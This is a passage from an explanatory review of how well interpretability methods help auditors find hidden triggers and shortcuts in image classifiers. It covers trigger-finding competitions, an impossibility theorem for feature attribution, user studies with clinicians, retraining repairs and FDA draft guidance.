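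Random guessing would be correct 12.5 per cent of the time. No single method reached 50 per cent, and the score to beat in a later competition was 49 per cent. If people either recognised the trigger or guessed at random, a score of 49 per cent would mean they recognised it about 42 per cent of the time. Combining all nine methods gave the best result, but the improvement was not statistically significant. No method generally succeeded on the style triggers.

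As part of the experiment, Casper and colleagues ran something close to a search for critical filters. They doubled the activation of each unit in the network's second-to-last layer, found the ten units that most increased the score of the affected class, and generated pictures of what those units respond to. These pictures helped people less than pictures generated from the class's output unit did. The researchers suggest that the network recognised the trigger through a pattern across several units, and that many of the top ten units responded to features unrelated to the flaw. This is direct evidence against audits that inspect critical filters one at a time, although it comes from a single network.

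The 49 per cent is not a detection rate for a real audit, because the participants knew that something was wrong, the images already targeted the affected class, and the right answer was on the list. An auditor of an ImageNet classifier would have to inspect 1,000 classes and decide which of the generated images looked out of place. Networks also tend to learn implanted triggers very strongly, which makes the triggers easier to find than most natural shortcuts. But the participants were members of the public, and an experienced auditor might do better.

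One of the new methods, SNAFUE, also found weaknesses that nobody had planted. It generates patches that mislead the network, then searches about 265,000 natural images for those that the network represents most similarly to the patches. Adding a picture of a cat can make a network mistake an envelope for a carton, and adding a picture of young children can make it mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle. The second error may occur because children often ride tricycles in the training photographs.

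To see how common such errors are, the researchers ran the search on 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes. In 963 of them, the best natural patch caused the intended error in at least half of the pictures. When they tried to make the network mistake clothing for vehicles and other traffic objects, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked that often. The search can therefore find unplanned weaknesses, mostly between similar classes, but nobody knows how many others it missed.

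### The 2024 competition

The same research group then invited others to improve on this result. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that a team led by Jieun Yun beat the 49 per cent and set a new record, using a more refined version of one of the earlier methods to generate patches. The new entries still could not help people identify the style triggers. But between the original study and the competition, researchers found methods that helped people identify every patch and every ordinary object.

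The organisers had hidden four more flaws in the network and asked entrants to find them by any means. The rules, published in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, allowed one guess per flaw. Entrants had no list of options, so the task was much closer to an audit than the multiple-choice survey was.

| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and others | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |
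| Nicolson | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| Moore and others | spoon | basket (wrong) | chair | potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree (wrong) |
| Nguyen | spoon | barrel (wrong) | white dog (wrong) | boxing gloves (wrong) |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right, although these triggers worked only 18 to 40 per cent of the time. This is the best evidence so far that people can find a hidden cue without any pictures that reveal it. The wrong guesses included "barrel" for the carrot, which made the network predict "drum", and "boxing gloves" for the potted plant, which made it predict "punching bag". A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves often appear near punching bags, so the class's ordinary features probably obscured the planted one in these cases.

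Both entries that found all four flaws used a clean network for comparison. Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, produces a concept activation vector from a word instead of from example pictures. CLIP turns the word into numbers, and a simple trained layer converts these into a direction in the network's activations. Nicolson used a language model to list thousands of possible concepts, measured how sensitive each class was to them, and subtracted the sensitivities of a clean ImageNet network. The clean network also responds to drumsticks and barrels, so the subtraction removes them and leaves the carrot.

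The X-ray auditor has no such reference. If doctors wrote on most of the films of sick patients, every network trained on those films may have learned to use the ink, and subtracting one network's sensitivities from another's would remove the shortcut the auditor needs to find. A network trained at a hospital without pen marks would be a better reference, but it would differ in many other ways. The entrants also knew there were exactly four flaws, each triggered by an ordinary object, whereas an auditor does not know when to stop looking.

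Methods that generate triggers can also raise false alarms. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025) explains that existing methods can mistake faint, meaningless noise for a real trigger when the noise also changes the prediction. Almost any network has such noise patterns, so these methods can flag clean networks as flawed. *DISTIL* proposes to avoid this by using an image generator to restrict the search, and it needs no training data. The 2024 competition included only networks known to contain flaws, so its results do not show how often the winning methods would have reported a flaw in a clean network.

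### Cues that are missing from the pictures

Heatmaps, activation examples and ablations all show what a network does with particular pictures, so they cannot reveal a filter that responds only to a cue missing from those pictures. In the toy network from the first section, each filter adds $w_k^c F_k$ to the class score. If no picture contains pen marks, a filter that responds only to ink has $F_k = 0$ every time. It adds nothing to any score or heatmap, and switching it off changes no prediction. An auditor who looks only at these explanations will see no sign of the weight $w_k^c$, even if it is very large.

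A rare cue is easy to miss as well. If the cue appears in a share $p$ of the pictures and the auditor inspects $n$ of them at random, the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If 0.5 per cent of films have pen marks, an auditor who looks at heatmaps for 100 randomly chosen films has a 39 per cent chance of seeing at least one marked film, and would still have to recognise the marks as a problem. Grouping similar heatmaps by computer, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse pictures, makes it practical to check many more pictures, but those pictures still have to contain the cue.

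Casper and colleagues conclude that most explanation methods depend on a dataset and so describe a network's behaviour only on familiar pictures, although many people want explanations to learn how it will behave on unfamiliar ones. If the dataset does contain the failures, an auditor may learn as much by checking the network's answers directly.

Explanations can still be useful on familiar data. The horse classifier had correct answers to inspect, and only the heatmaps led researchers to the watermark. The limit also doesn't apply to everything an auditor can extract from a network. The weights exist whether or not any picture activates them, which is why the competition entrants could find a carrot without having a picture of one in the right context. The heatmaps in Cardozo and colleagues' experiments also differed on pictures without the cue, so training on a shortcut can change a network's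 response to unrelated pictures, but it is difficult to identify the cue from such a change.

### What an impossibility theorem rules out

Better data would not solve every problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that score how much each input feature, such as a pixel, contributes to a model's output. The theorem covers methods with two properties that their designers usually present as advantages.

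A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the output for the current input and the average output for some baseline, such as a black picture. Write $f(x)$ for the output, $\phi_j$ for the contribution of feature $j$ and $\mu$ for the baseline. Then

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

A method is linear if each feature's contribution depends only on that feature's own function whenever the output is a sum of functions of single features. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which applies Shapley values to input features.

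The problem is easiest to see with one feature and one baseline value. Let $t$ be the darkness of a pen mark, which is 0 in the baseline and 5 in the current X-ray. Completeness requires the contribution of $t$ to be $f(5) - f(0)$. The table shows four invented networks whose output is linear between the listed values.

| Network | $f(0)$ | $f(3)$ | $f(5)$ | $f(6)$ | Contribution of the mark | Effect of a slightly darker mark |
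|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | none |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | score rises |
| C | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | score falls |
| D | 0 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | score rises |

The mark's contribution is the same in networks A, B and C, but they respond differently when the mark is darker. In network D the mark's contribution is zero, yet any change in its darkness changes the score, so an auditor would be wrong to infer from the zero that the network ignores the mark.

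Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features and state it as a limit on any test that uses only the contributions. Suppose a user wants to know whether a network responds to small changes in a feature. Sensitivity is the probability that the user says yes when the answer is yes, and specificity is the probability that the user says no when the answer is no, both in the worst case over all the networks under consideration. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, or a total of 1. The theorem implies that no rule for reading the contributions can guarantee a higher total.

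The proof assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the set of possible networks is rich enough to contain many functions made of straight pieces, like the four in the table. Neural networks of reasonable size easily meet this last condition.

In the table, the contribution equals the change in the score when someone removes the mark completely. An auditor who wants to know that change will still get the right answer for all four networks if the baseline is the same X-ray without ink. But the usual baseline for Integrated Gradients is a black picture, which removes the patient's lungs along with the ink.

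The theorem also concerns the worst case, and networks produced by ordinary training might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore examined average performance in a theoretical model and on eight standard datasets, including images, and found that complete and linear methods can still fail. Their result does not rule out reliable explanations of linear models. Nor does it rule out using the gradient for the narrow purpose of measuring how the output responds to an extremely small change in the input.

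They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the network many times on altered inputs, as an auditor does when adding or erasing pen marks. There are far too many combinations of pixels to test every possible cue this way, so the auditor needs a short list of candidates. For a flaw that nobody suspects, that list has to come from another source.

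## How people read explanations when judging a model

Suppose an auditor looks at a heatmap that correctly marks the ink on a chest X-ray. Researchers measure the heatmap's effect on the auditor in four ways. They can measure satisfaction by asking how clear and useful the heatmap seemed. They can measure the auditor's ability to predict the model by taking the heatmap away, showing new X-rays and asking what the classifier will answer. They can check whether the auditor makes better decisions, such as more accurate diagnoses or fewer releases of flawed classifiers. Or they can check whether the auditor's trust matches the classifier's reliability, with more trust in a sound classifier than in a flawed one.

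A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on the others. An auditor may find the heatmap clear but wrongly assume that the highlighted corner contains diseased tissue. Another may use the ink to predict the model's every answer without asking how the model will perform at a hospital where nobody writes on the films. The claim that experts can make informed decisions about a model's weaknesses and judge its real-world performance is about decisions and trust, but the survey behind it measured satisfaction.

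### The survey behind the claim

Tariq and colleagues recruited 30 people with a limited understanding of computer vision and 10 experts who routinely train and evaluate convolutional networks. Each person saw the bird classifier's answers for 10 test pictures, with three kinds of explanation for why it chose one species over another. The first came from the researchers' own filter method. The second came from Grad-CAM, a widely used variant of the heatmap described in the first section. The third came from SCOUT, which highlights the region that separates two classes. The participants' average ratings of each method follow.

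| Group and method | Understandability | Usefulness | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, Grad-CAM | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Non-experts, SCOUT | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Non-experts, filter method | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Experts, Grad-CAM | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Experts, SCOUT | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Experts, filter method | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The paper gives the scale as 0 to 4, but that cannot be right, because the experts' averages for the filter method are all above 4. A scale of 1 to 5 would fit the figures. On that scale, the experts liked the filter method and were roughly neutral about SCOUT.

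The experts preferred the filter method to Grad-CAM by 0.7 to 0.8 points, a clear gap, but there were only ten of them. Among the non-experts the gap was 0.2 to 0.4 points, and individual ratings typically differed from the average by about one point. No participant had to find a weakness in the classifier, forecast its accuracy, or judge it without an explanation. The statement about informed decisions is the researchers' interpretation of the high ratings.

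People are also poor judges of how well they have understood a model. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed 438 people explanations of a model that recommends loans. They asked each person how well they understood the model and tested them with questions that had right answers. The correlation between perceived understanding and test performance was 0.33, so one accounted for only about 11 per cent of the variation in the other. The loan model used a table of personal details, and the correlation may differ for vision models.

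In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians gave 100 chest X-ray heatmaps an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5, but the researchers had included only X-rays that the network classified correctly. The score therefore excludes the misclassified X-rays, which an auditor most needs to understand. Clinicians also find a heatmap plausible when it marks what they would have looked at, so if the network relies on something else, an accurate heatmap should look implausible to them.

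People may not distinguish one kind of explanation from another when they rate them. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* tested software that recognises genetic syndromes from photographs of faces and offers both heatmaps and a separate display of how relevant each region of the face was. Participants who found one useful tended to find the other useful too, and in their comments they used the two names interchangeably. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, 26 medical experts rated two kinds of heatmap reasonably well for clinical relevance and ease of understanding, but gave neutral answers when asked whether the heatmaps had improved their trust.

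### Predicting the model's answers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used a test with right and wrong answers instead of ratings. They recruited 1,150 online workers and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with a network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. Most participants saw a heatmap with each picture they studied, but nobody saw one during the test, because a heatmap can reveal the network's answer.

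One group saw no heatmaps at all. Another saw maps of whatever catches the eye in a picture, which have nothing to do with the network. This second group was a check on whether any coloured overlay would make people pay more attention. If $K$ is the number of pictures studied, the usefulness of an explanation is

$$U_K = \frac{\text{accuracy of people who studied } K \text{ pictures with explanations}}{\text{accuracy of people who studied them without}}$$

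and the final score combines the three rounds. A score of 1 means that the explanation made no difference.

The researchers used three tasks. For the first, they trained a network on a biased set of husky and wolf pictures so that it would tell the animals apart by backgrounds such as snow and grass. It was wrong about half of the pictures in the experiment, so people who used their knowledge of the animals to predict its answers would do no better than guessing. In the second task, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople cannot easily tell apart. The third used a standard ImageNet network that had trouble with kit foxes and red foxes and also got half of its answers wrong.

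| Participants saw | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

People predicted the husky network's answers correctly 62 per cent of the time on average without heatmaps, and 82 per cent with Grad-CAM. This required noticing that the background mattered, so it is good evidence that a heatmap can reveal an obvious shortcut to people with no training. The gains on the leaf task were smaller, and the plain gradient, one of the weakest methods for huskies, was among the best there. No method helped on the fox task, which is the closest of the three to an audit because participants had to work out when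 a generally accurate network goes wrong.

Colin and colleagues tested whether the heatmaps failed on foxes because they did not reflect what the network relied on. They deleted the pixels that each heatmap ranked highest and recorded how far the class score fell, a standard measure of faithfulness. Neither this measure nor the complexity of the heatmaps explained the failure, and on the other two tasks some of the most faithful methods were the least useful. The best predictor of failure was how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked.

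This fits Fel's distinction between "where" and "what", because knowing where to look helps little if both foxes look alike there. But the evidence is weak, because the highlighted regions looked alike for every method on the fox task, and anything else different about that task could also explain the failure.

If the missing "what" is the problem, explanations that use concepts should do better. Geng and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 465 people with three concept methods. CRAFT, which Fel had developed to supply the "what", scored 0.89 on huskies and wolves, 1.00 on otters and beavers and 0.92 on foxes, so it did not help on any of the tasks. An older method, ACE, scored 1.01, 0.96 and 0.93. The researchers' own method, VisionLogic, scored 1.25, 1.10 and 0.98. Its advantage over no explanation was statistically significant for huskies and wolves. In the otter task, people who saw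 no explanation were already right 89 per cent of the time, which left little room for improvement.

Nine explanation methods have failed to help people predict an ImageNet network's mistakes on foxes. All the participants were members of the public, and those in the first study spent only five to eight minutes on the task. Experts with a whole day might do better. But the test was easier than an audit in one way: participants predicted the network's answers for pictures like those they had just studied, while an auditor may have to predict what a model will do at a new hospital.

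### Clinicians and a biased model

In the husky experiment, people's only task was to work out how the network behaved. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians notice a bad model while they are busy with a diagnosis. This matters in practice because the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent enough for clinicians to review.

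The researchers recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each received descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They diagnosed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. One biased model, described in University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps marked signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

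Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time.

| Help from | Change in accuracy, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and showing them heatmaps recovered 2.3 of those points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may have done nothing, or they may have prevented more than half of the damage. The result is worrying because the heatmaps correctly showed that the model was relying on bones when the question was about lungs, and many clinicians followed its prediction anyway. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

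An auditor would be more likely than the clinicians to notice the bias. The clinicians each saw only three biased predictions, mixed with sound ones, and their job was to diagnose the patient. Someone looking for faults in a hundred heatmaps from the biased model alone might well notice that they all marked bones. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this, but their result counts against releasing a doubtful model in the hope that its users will catch the errors.

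Later trials have not settled the matter. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that Grad-CAM raised radiologists' accuracy from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent and cut reading time by about a quarter. Only three radiologists took part, and each read the same 912 images first without heatmaps and then with them, so the second look alone could have improved their accuracy. The study also did not give the radiologists a biased model.

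*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared qualified radiographers with students. The radiographers were more accurate in every condition, including when the AI was wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups did worse than the researchers had expected, perhaps because they viewed the images on their own devices. Professional experience may protect people from a misleading model, but this study is only weak evidence for that.

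*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heatmaps often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was unclear. In several studies, explanations that used similar cases or named concepts were associated with improvements in both opinions and decisions. The reviewers treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as being at high risk of bias, which would include the trial with three radiologists.

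Heatmaps can still help doctors see where to look on a patient's film, even if the doctors learn nothing about the model's weaknesses. Doctors interviewed for *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* liked them for locating a single abnormality.

### When better understanding lowers trust

Explanations should lower people's trust in a flawed model, though developers often hope they will increase trust. The study by Kaufman and colleagues is useful here because it compared a biased model with a fairer one. Its experiments had 818 participants in total, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning. The biased model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex to recommend loans, and in a test set it recommended them for 24 per cent of men and 1.4 per cent of women. Participants saw charts or tables from tools such as SHAP and LIME,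 showing how much each of these facts had pushed the model towards a yes or a no. The study used no pictures or filters.

People who better understood the biased model tended to trust it slightly less (correlation −0.28). The researchers attributed this to perceived bias, because understanding made no significant difference to trust once their statistical analysis accounted for perceived bias. They then ran three experiments and measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary.

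- Adding explicit figures to a chart that had left people to infer them raised comprehension by 0.68 and perceived bias by 0.22, and lowered trust by 0.26.
- Replacing the biased model with a fairer one lowered perceived bias by 0.33 and raised trust by 0.44.
- Keeping the biased model but showing it in a more complicated display lowered perceived bias by 0.27 and raised trust by 0.20, compared with a simpler display. Comprehension hardly changed.

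In the first two experiments, participants' trust changed as it should. In the third, changing the display raised trust nearly half as much as a real improvement in the model had. A developer could make a biased model look acceptable this way, deliberately or by accident. Participants also trusted the model far more when they expected it to give them a loan or agreed with its refusal. This matters for audits because an auditor employed by the developer also has a stake in the outcome.

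The bias in the loan experiment was unusually easy to recognise because the word "sex" appeared in the display and most people have heard of discrimination against women. When filter 504 of the bird classifier responds to something near a branch, the auditor has to identify that thing before judging whether the response is a problem. When the flaws were less familiar, heatmaps did not lead the 200 people in Adebayo and colleagues' study to reject the networks.

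### What an explanation is worth in a decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose to value an explanation by how much it improves decisions. Their method starts from a list of possible actions $a$, a list of possible states of the world $s$, and a payoff $u(a,s)$ for each combination. If $V$ is the information available, an ideal decision-maker who always chooses the best action would earn on average

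$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_a \, \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s) \mid V = v\big]\Big]$$

No real person with the same information can do better on average. Write $R_\varnothing$ for the payoff from the best single action when nothing is known about the case, and $R_X$ for the payoff when the decision-maker has all the details $X$. The difference $R_X - R_\varnothing$ is the most that any explanation could add for someone who would otherwise choose that single action. The value that people actually get from an explanation is

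$$\Delta = B_{\text{with}} - B_{\text{without}}$$

where $B$ is the average payoff that real people achieve with or without it. Researchers can measure this by giving the explanation to a random half of the participants.

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation has no value to an ideal decision-maker. Software computes the explanation from the picture and the prediction, so an ideal decision-maker could work out everything in it from those two. Explanations are useful only because people miss things, so their value depends on what the people reading them would have missed.

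Suppose 30 per cent of the classifiers that reach an auditor are flawed, and each classifier must be released or withheld. Releasing a sound one earns 10, releasing a flawed one loses 20, and withholding any classifier earns nothing.

| Auditors' information | Sound classifiers released | Flawed classifiers released | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so they release everything | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
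| Test scores and misclassified pictures | 90% | 60% | 2.7 |
| The same, with explanations that expose flaws | 80% | 30% | 3.8 |
| The same, with explanations that only cause doubt | 60% | 40% | 1.8 |
| Perfect knowledge | 100% | 0% | 7.0 |

The third figure is 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.3 × 20 = 3.8. The explanations in that row are worth 3.8 − 2.7 = 1.1, about a quarter of the 4.3 that perfect knowledge would add to the test scores. With the explanations in the fourth row, auditors release fewer flawed classifiers but also fewer sound ones, in the same proportion, so the explanations' value is −0.9. The ten experts who rated the filter method could have given it 4.5 for understandability in either row.

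The payoffs matter as much as the percentages. If the penalty for releasing a flawed classifier is 100 instead of 20, auditors with test scores alone average −11.7, and those with the better explanations average −3.4. The explanations now raise the average by 8.3, which would look excellent if a study reported only the improvement, but both groups do worse than someone who withholds every classifier and earns 0.

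Guo and colleagues applied their measures to two earlier experiments in which people judged text with help from an AI. In the first, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did badly on their own. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model improved their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words improved it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlap, so much of the benefit may not have depended on which words were highlighted. In the second experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Their unaided judgements already contained nearly all the useful information in the explanations.

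Given that second result, anyone who wants to test the filter method could first run an easier test of how well experts choose between releasing and withholding a model when they see only test scores and misclassified pictures. If they already do well, filters cannot add much.

In a small audit in the same paper, a language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for people and judged whether a text model had learned from toxic comments, using sparse autoencoder features as the explanation. The three most important features contained almost all the information that an ideal decision-maker could use. Qwen3-14B's decisions did not improve with one or two features, but improved by 2 percentage points with three and 4 points with five.

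## What the findings can justify: release, restriction, repair or more testing

An auditor can recommend that the developer release a classifier, withhold it, limit where people use it, repair it or test it further. Which option makes sense depends on the finding.

| Finding | What it can justify | What the decision still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A suspicion from explanations alone | Testing with edited pictures | A control edit |
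| A confirmed shortcut | Withholding, restricting or repairing the classifier, and collecting pictures without the cue | Accuracy without the cue, and how common the cue is at the new site |
| An audit that found nothing | Very little on its own | The audit's detection rate, and test results from the new site |
| Good results on labelled pictures from the new site | Release at that site | A way to notice later changes |

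A confirmed shortcut is enough to reject the claim that the classifier works wherever its test score was good, and it shows the developer which pictures to collect. In the earlier X-ray example, only 50 test films lacked pen marks, so accuracy on unmarked films could have been from about 46 to 72 per cent. With 500 such films and the same measured accuracy, the range would shrink to 56 to 64 per cent.

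Restricting a model's use is more helpful when its weakness affects a group that staff can recognise for themselves, such as patients X-rayed in bed, than it would be for the pen-mark classifier. That classifier would be highly accurate if used only where doctors write on the films of sick patients, but its output would mostly duplicate the judgement of doctors who had already picked out those patients.

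### How little a clean audit proves

Bayes' rule shows how far an audit that found nothing should change anyone's mind. Write $p$ for the share of classifiers that are flawed, $d$ for the share of flawed classifiers that the audit flags, and $f$ for the share of sound ones that it flags by mistake. The probability that a classifier is flawed even though it passed is

$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

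Suppose 300 of 1,000 classifiers are flawed, and the audit flags half of the flawed ones and a fifth of the sound ones. Then 150 flawed and 560 sound classifiers pass, so a classifier that passes still has a 21 per cent chance of being flawed, down from 30 per cent before the audit. The table changes only the detection rate.

| Detection rate | Chance that a classifier that passed is flawed |
|---|---|
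| 20% | 30% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 90% | 5% |
| 95% | 3% |

Nobody knows which row describes a real audit. Entrants in the 2024 competition identified 75 per cent of the hidden triggers, but they knew there were four to find.

In the same figures, the audit flags 150 flawed classifiers and 140 sound ones. Because a flag is right only 52 per cent of the time, a flagged classifier should be tested before it is rejected.

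A single detection rate also hides differences between types of flaw. Suppose half of the flaws are visible, such as ink, and the audit catches 90 per cent of them. The other half are differences in contrast or sharpness, and it catches 10 per cent of those, so the average detection rate is 50 per cent. A clean audit is then weak evidence of soundness in general. It lowers the chance of a visible flaw from 15 per cent to 2, but raises the chance of a contrast or sharpness flaw from 15 per cent to 19.

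A second audit helps if it can catch what the first one missed. Two independent audits that each detect 75 per cent of flaws would leave a 4 per cent risk, compared with 12 per cent after one. If both auditors work from the same hospital's films, they may well miss the same flaws, in which case the risk would stay near 12 per cent.

### Retraining towards the critical filters

Tariq and Zia used critical filters to repair the bird classifier as well as to flag its errors. They had already collected the filters that each species typically relies on. They then trained the classifier further, rewarding it for activating the typical filters of the correct species and penalising it for activating others:

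$$L = L_{CE} - \lambda_1 \sum_k m_k^c f_k + \lambda_2 \sum_k (1 - m_k^c) f_k$$

Here $L_{CE}$ is the ordinary classification error, $m_k^c$ is high if filter $k$ is typical of species $c$, and $f_k$ indicates whether the filter is active in the current picture. The printed equations again contain the minus sign twice. The researchers tried eight combinations of the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.

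| Version of the classifier | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 69.48% |
| Ordinary further training | 70.2% |
| Further training with the filter terms, average of eight settings | 70.39% |
| Further training with the filter terms, best setting | 70.64% |

Most of the improvement came from training for longer. The filter terms added at most 0.44 points, or about 25 of the 5,794 test pictures, and three of the eight settings did no better than ordinary further training. The setting that scores best of eight on a test set also tends to score lower on new pictures.

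Individual species changed much more than the total. Recall rose from 30 to 70 per cent for the boat-tailed grackle and from 57 to 77 per cent for the marsh wren, but fell from 50 to 30 per cent for the American crow and from 67 to 50 per cent for the black-footed albatross. Each species has about 30 test pictures, so the classifier recognised roughly 12 more grackles and 6 fewer crows.

Tariq and Zia suggest, but did not test, that the original classifier had recognised some of the crows through biases that the repair weakened. They also give no results by species for ordinary further training, which might have produced equally large swings. Among 200 species, the largest changes will look dramatic even if they are partly due to chance.

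A more basic problem is that the method takes the typical filters from the classifier's own confident and correct predictions, which may rely on a shortcut. In the X-ray classifier, those filters would include the one for pen marks, because ink helps the classifier get marked films right. Retraining would then strengthen the shortcut. Tariq and Zia acknowledge that the filters are less useful when the original classifier is inaccurate or overfitted, but a classifier with a shortcut can have excellent test accuracy. They tested the repair on one network and one collection of bird photographs, with no pictures from another source.

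### Retraining the heatmap

A repair can avoid this problem by using a source outside the classifier to define the right evidence. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) does this in three steps.

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, proposes visual concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird.
2. A second model outlines those concepts in the training pictures. After the researchers dropped concepts that rarely appeared, 1,852 remained for 500 ImageNet classes.
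3. The network trains on 1,500 pictures, three from each class, until its heatmaps fall inside the outlines.

Write $\Phi_p$ for the heatmap's value at position $p$, between 0 and 1, $S$ for the outlined positions and $\bar{S}$ for the rest. Training reduces

$$L_{\text{align}} = -\frac{0.5}{|S|} \sum_{p \in S} \log \Phi_p \;-\; \frac{1.2}{|\bar{S}|} \sum_{p \in \bar{S}} \log (1 - \Phi_p)$$

The first term is large when the heatmap is faint on the concepts, and the second is large when the heatmap is bright elsewhere. A separate term rewards the network for continuing to predict the same class.

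The researchers applied the method to three vision transformers and a convolutional network. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the 500 classes used in the repair and for the others.

| Test pictures | Classes used in the repair | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | +0.38 | +0.35 |
| Photographs chosen because networks fail on them (ImageNet-A) | +7.31 | +7.98 |
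| Objects in varied settings and at varied angles (ObjectNet) | +6.06 | +6.49 |
| Art, cartoons and sculptures (ImageNet-R) | +4.45 | +2.52 |
| Sketches | +2.38 | +0.83 |

These gains are much larger than those from the critical filters, and they appear under distribution shift, where a repair matters most. The network also improved on classes it had not seen during the repair, so it did not just memorise 1,500 pictures. A developer who checked only ordinary ImageNet accuracy would have seen almost no change.

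The repaired networks are still poor on difficult pictures. One transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 17.2 to 25.4 per cent for the other classes, so it still gets about three in four wrong. The exact figures are also uncertain, because the paper gives that transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-R after repair as 36.7 per cent in one place and 48.5 per cent in another.

Most of the method's benefit came from training the network on where the object was, and named concepts contributed less than the title suggests. On ImageNet-A, training with a plain outline of the whole object raised the transformer's accuracy from 16.1 to 24.1 per cent, and training with concepts instead raised it to 26.1.

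Using these concepts to repair a model can also introduce a shortcut. Elisha and colleagues count water as useful context for recognising a duck, and a branch for a lorikeet. If a classifier will be used on images of ducks away from water, its developer would have to remove "water" from the list of concepts before the repair.

### Why a repaired model needs a new audit

Retraining changes the weights, so the earlier audit no longer describes the network. A filter may respond to something new, so its old name may no longer fit. In the bird experiment, the classifier recognised one bird before the repair but mistook it for a whip-poor-will afterwards, apparently because of a similar texture.

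The new audit should not rely on the kind of explanation that the repair trained the network to produce. When Elisha and colleagues left out the term that keeps predictions stable, the heatmaps came to resemble the outlines closely, but accuracy dropped. One transformer's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 81.5 per cent before any repair to 79.8 per cent. An auditor who looked only at the heatmaps would have approved the worse network. Edited pictures and pictures from another source are better checks, because the repair did not optimise for them.

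### What regulators ask for

In the United States, developers of medical AI usually need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell it. The FDA's nonbinding draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), describes what an application should contain. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing this guidance is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

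The draft clearly describes the shortcut problem, with examples such as skin photographs in which a ruler appears beside the melanomas, and data in which all the pictures of diseased patients came from one instrument. It warns that such cues are particularly hard to spot if the test data contain them too. Its main remedy is better test data. Test pictures should generally come from sites that did not supply training data, and three or more US sites in different regions may be appropriate. Developers should also report results by patient group, site and equipment.

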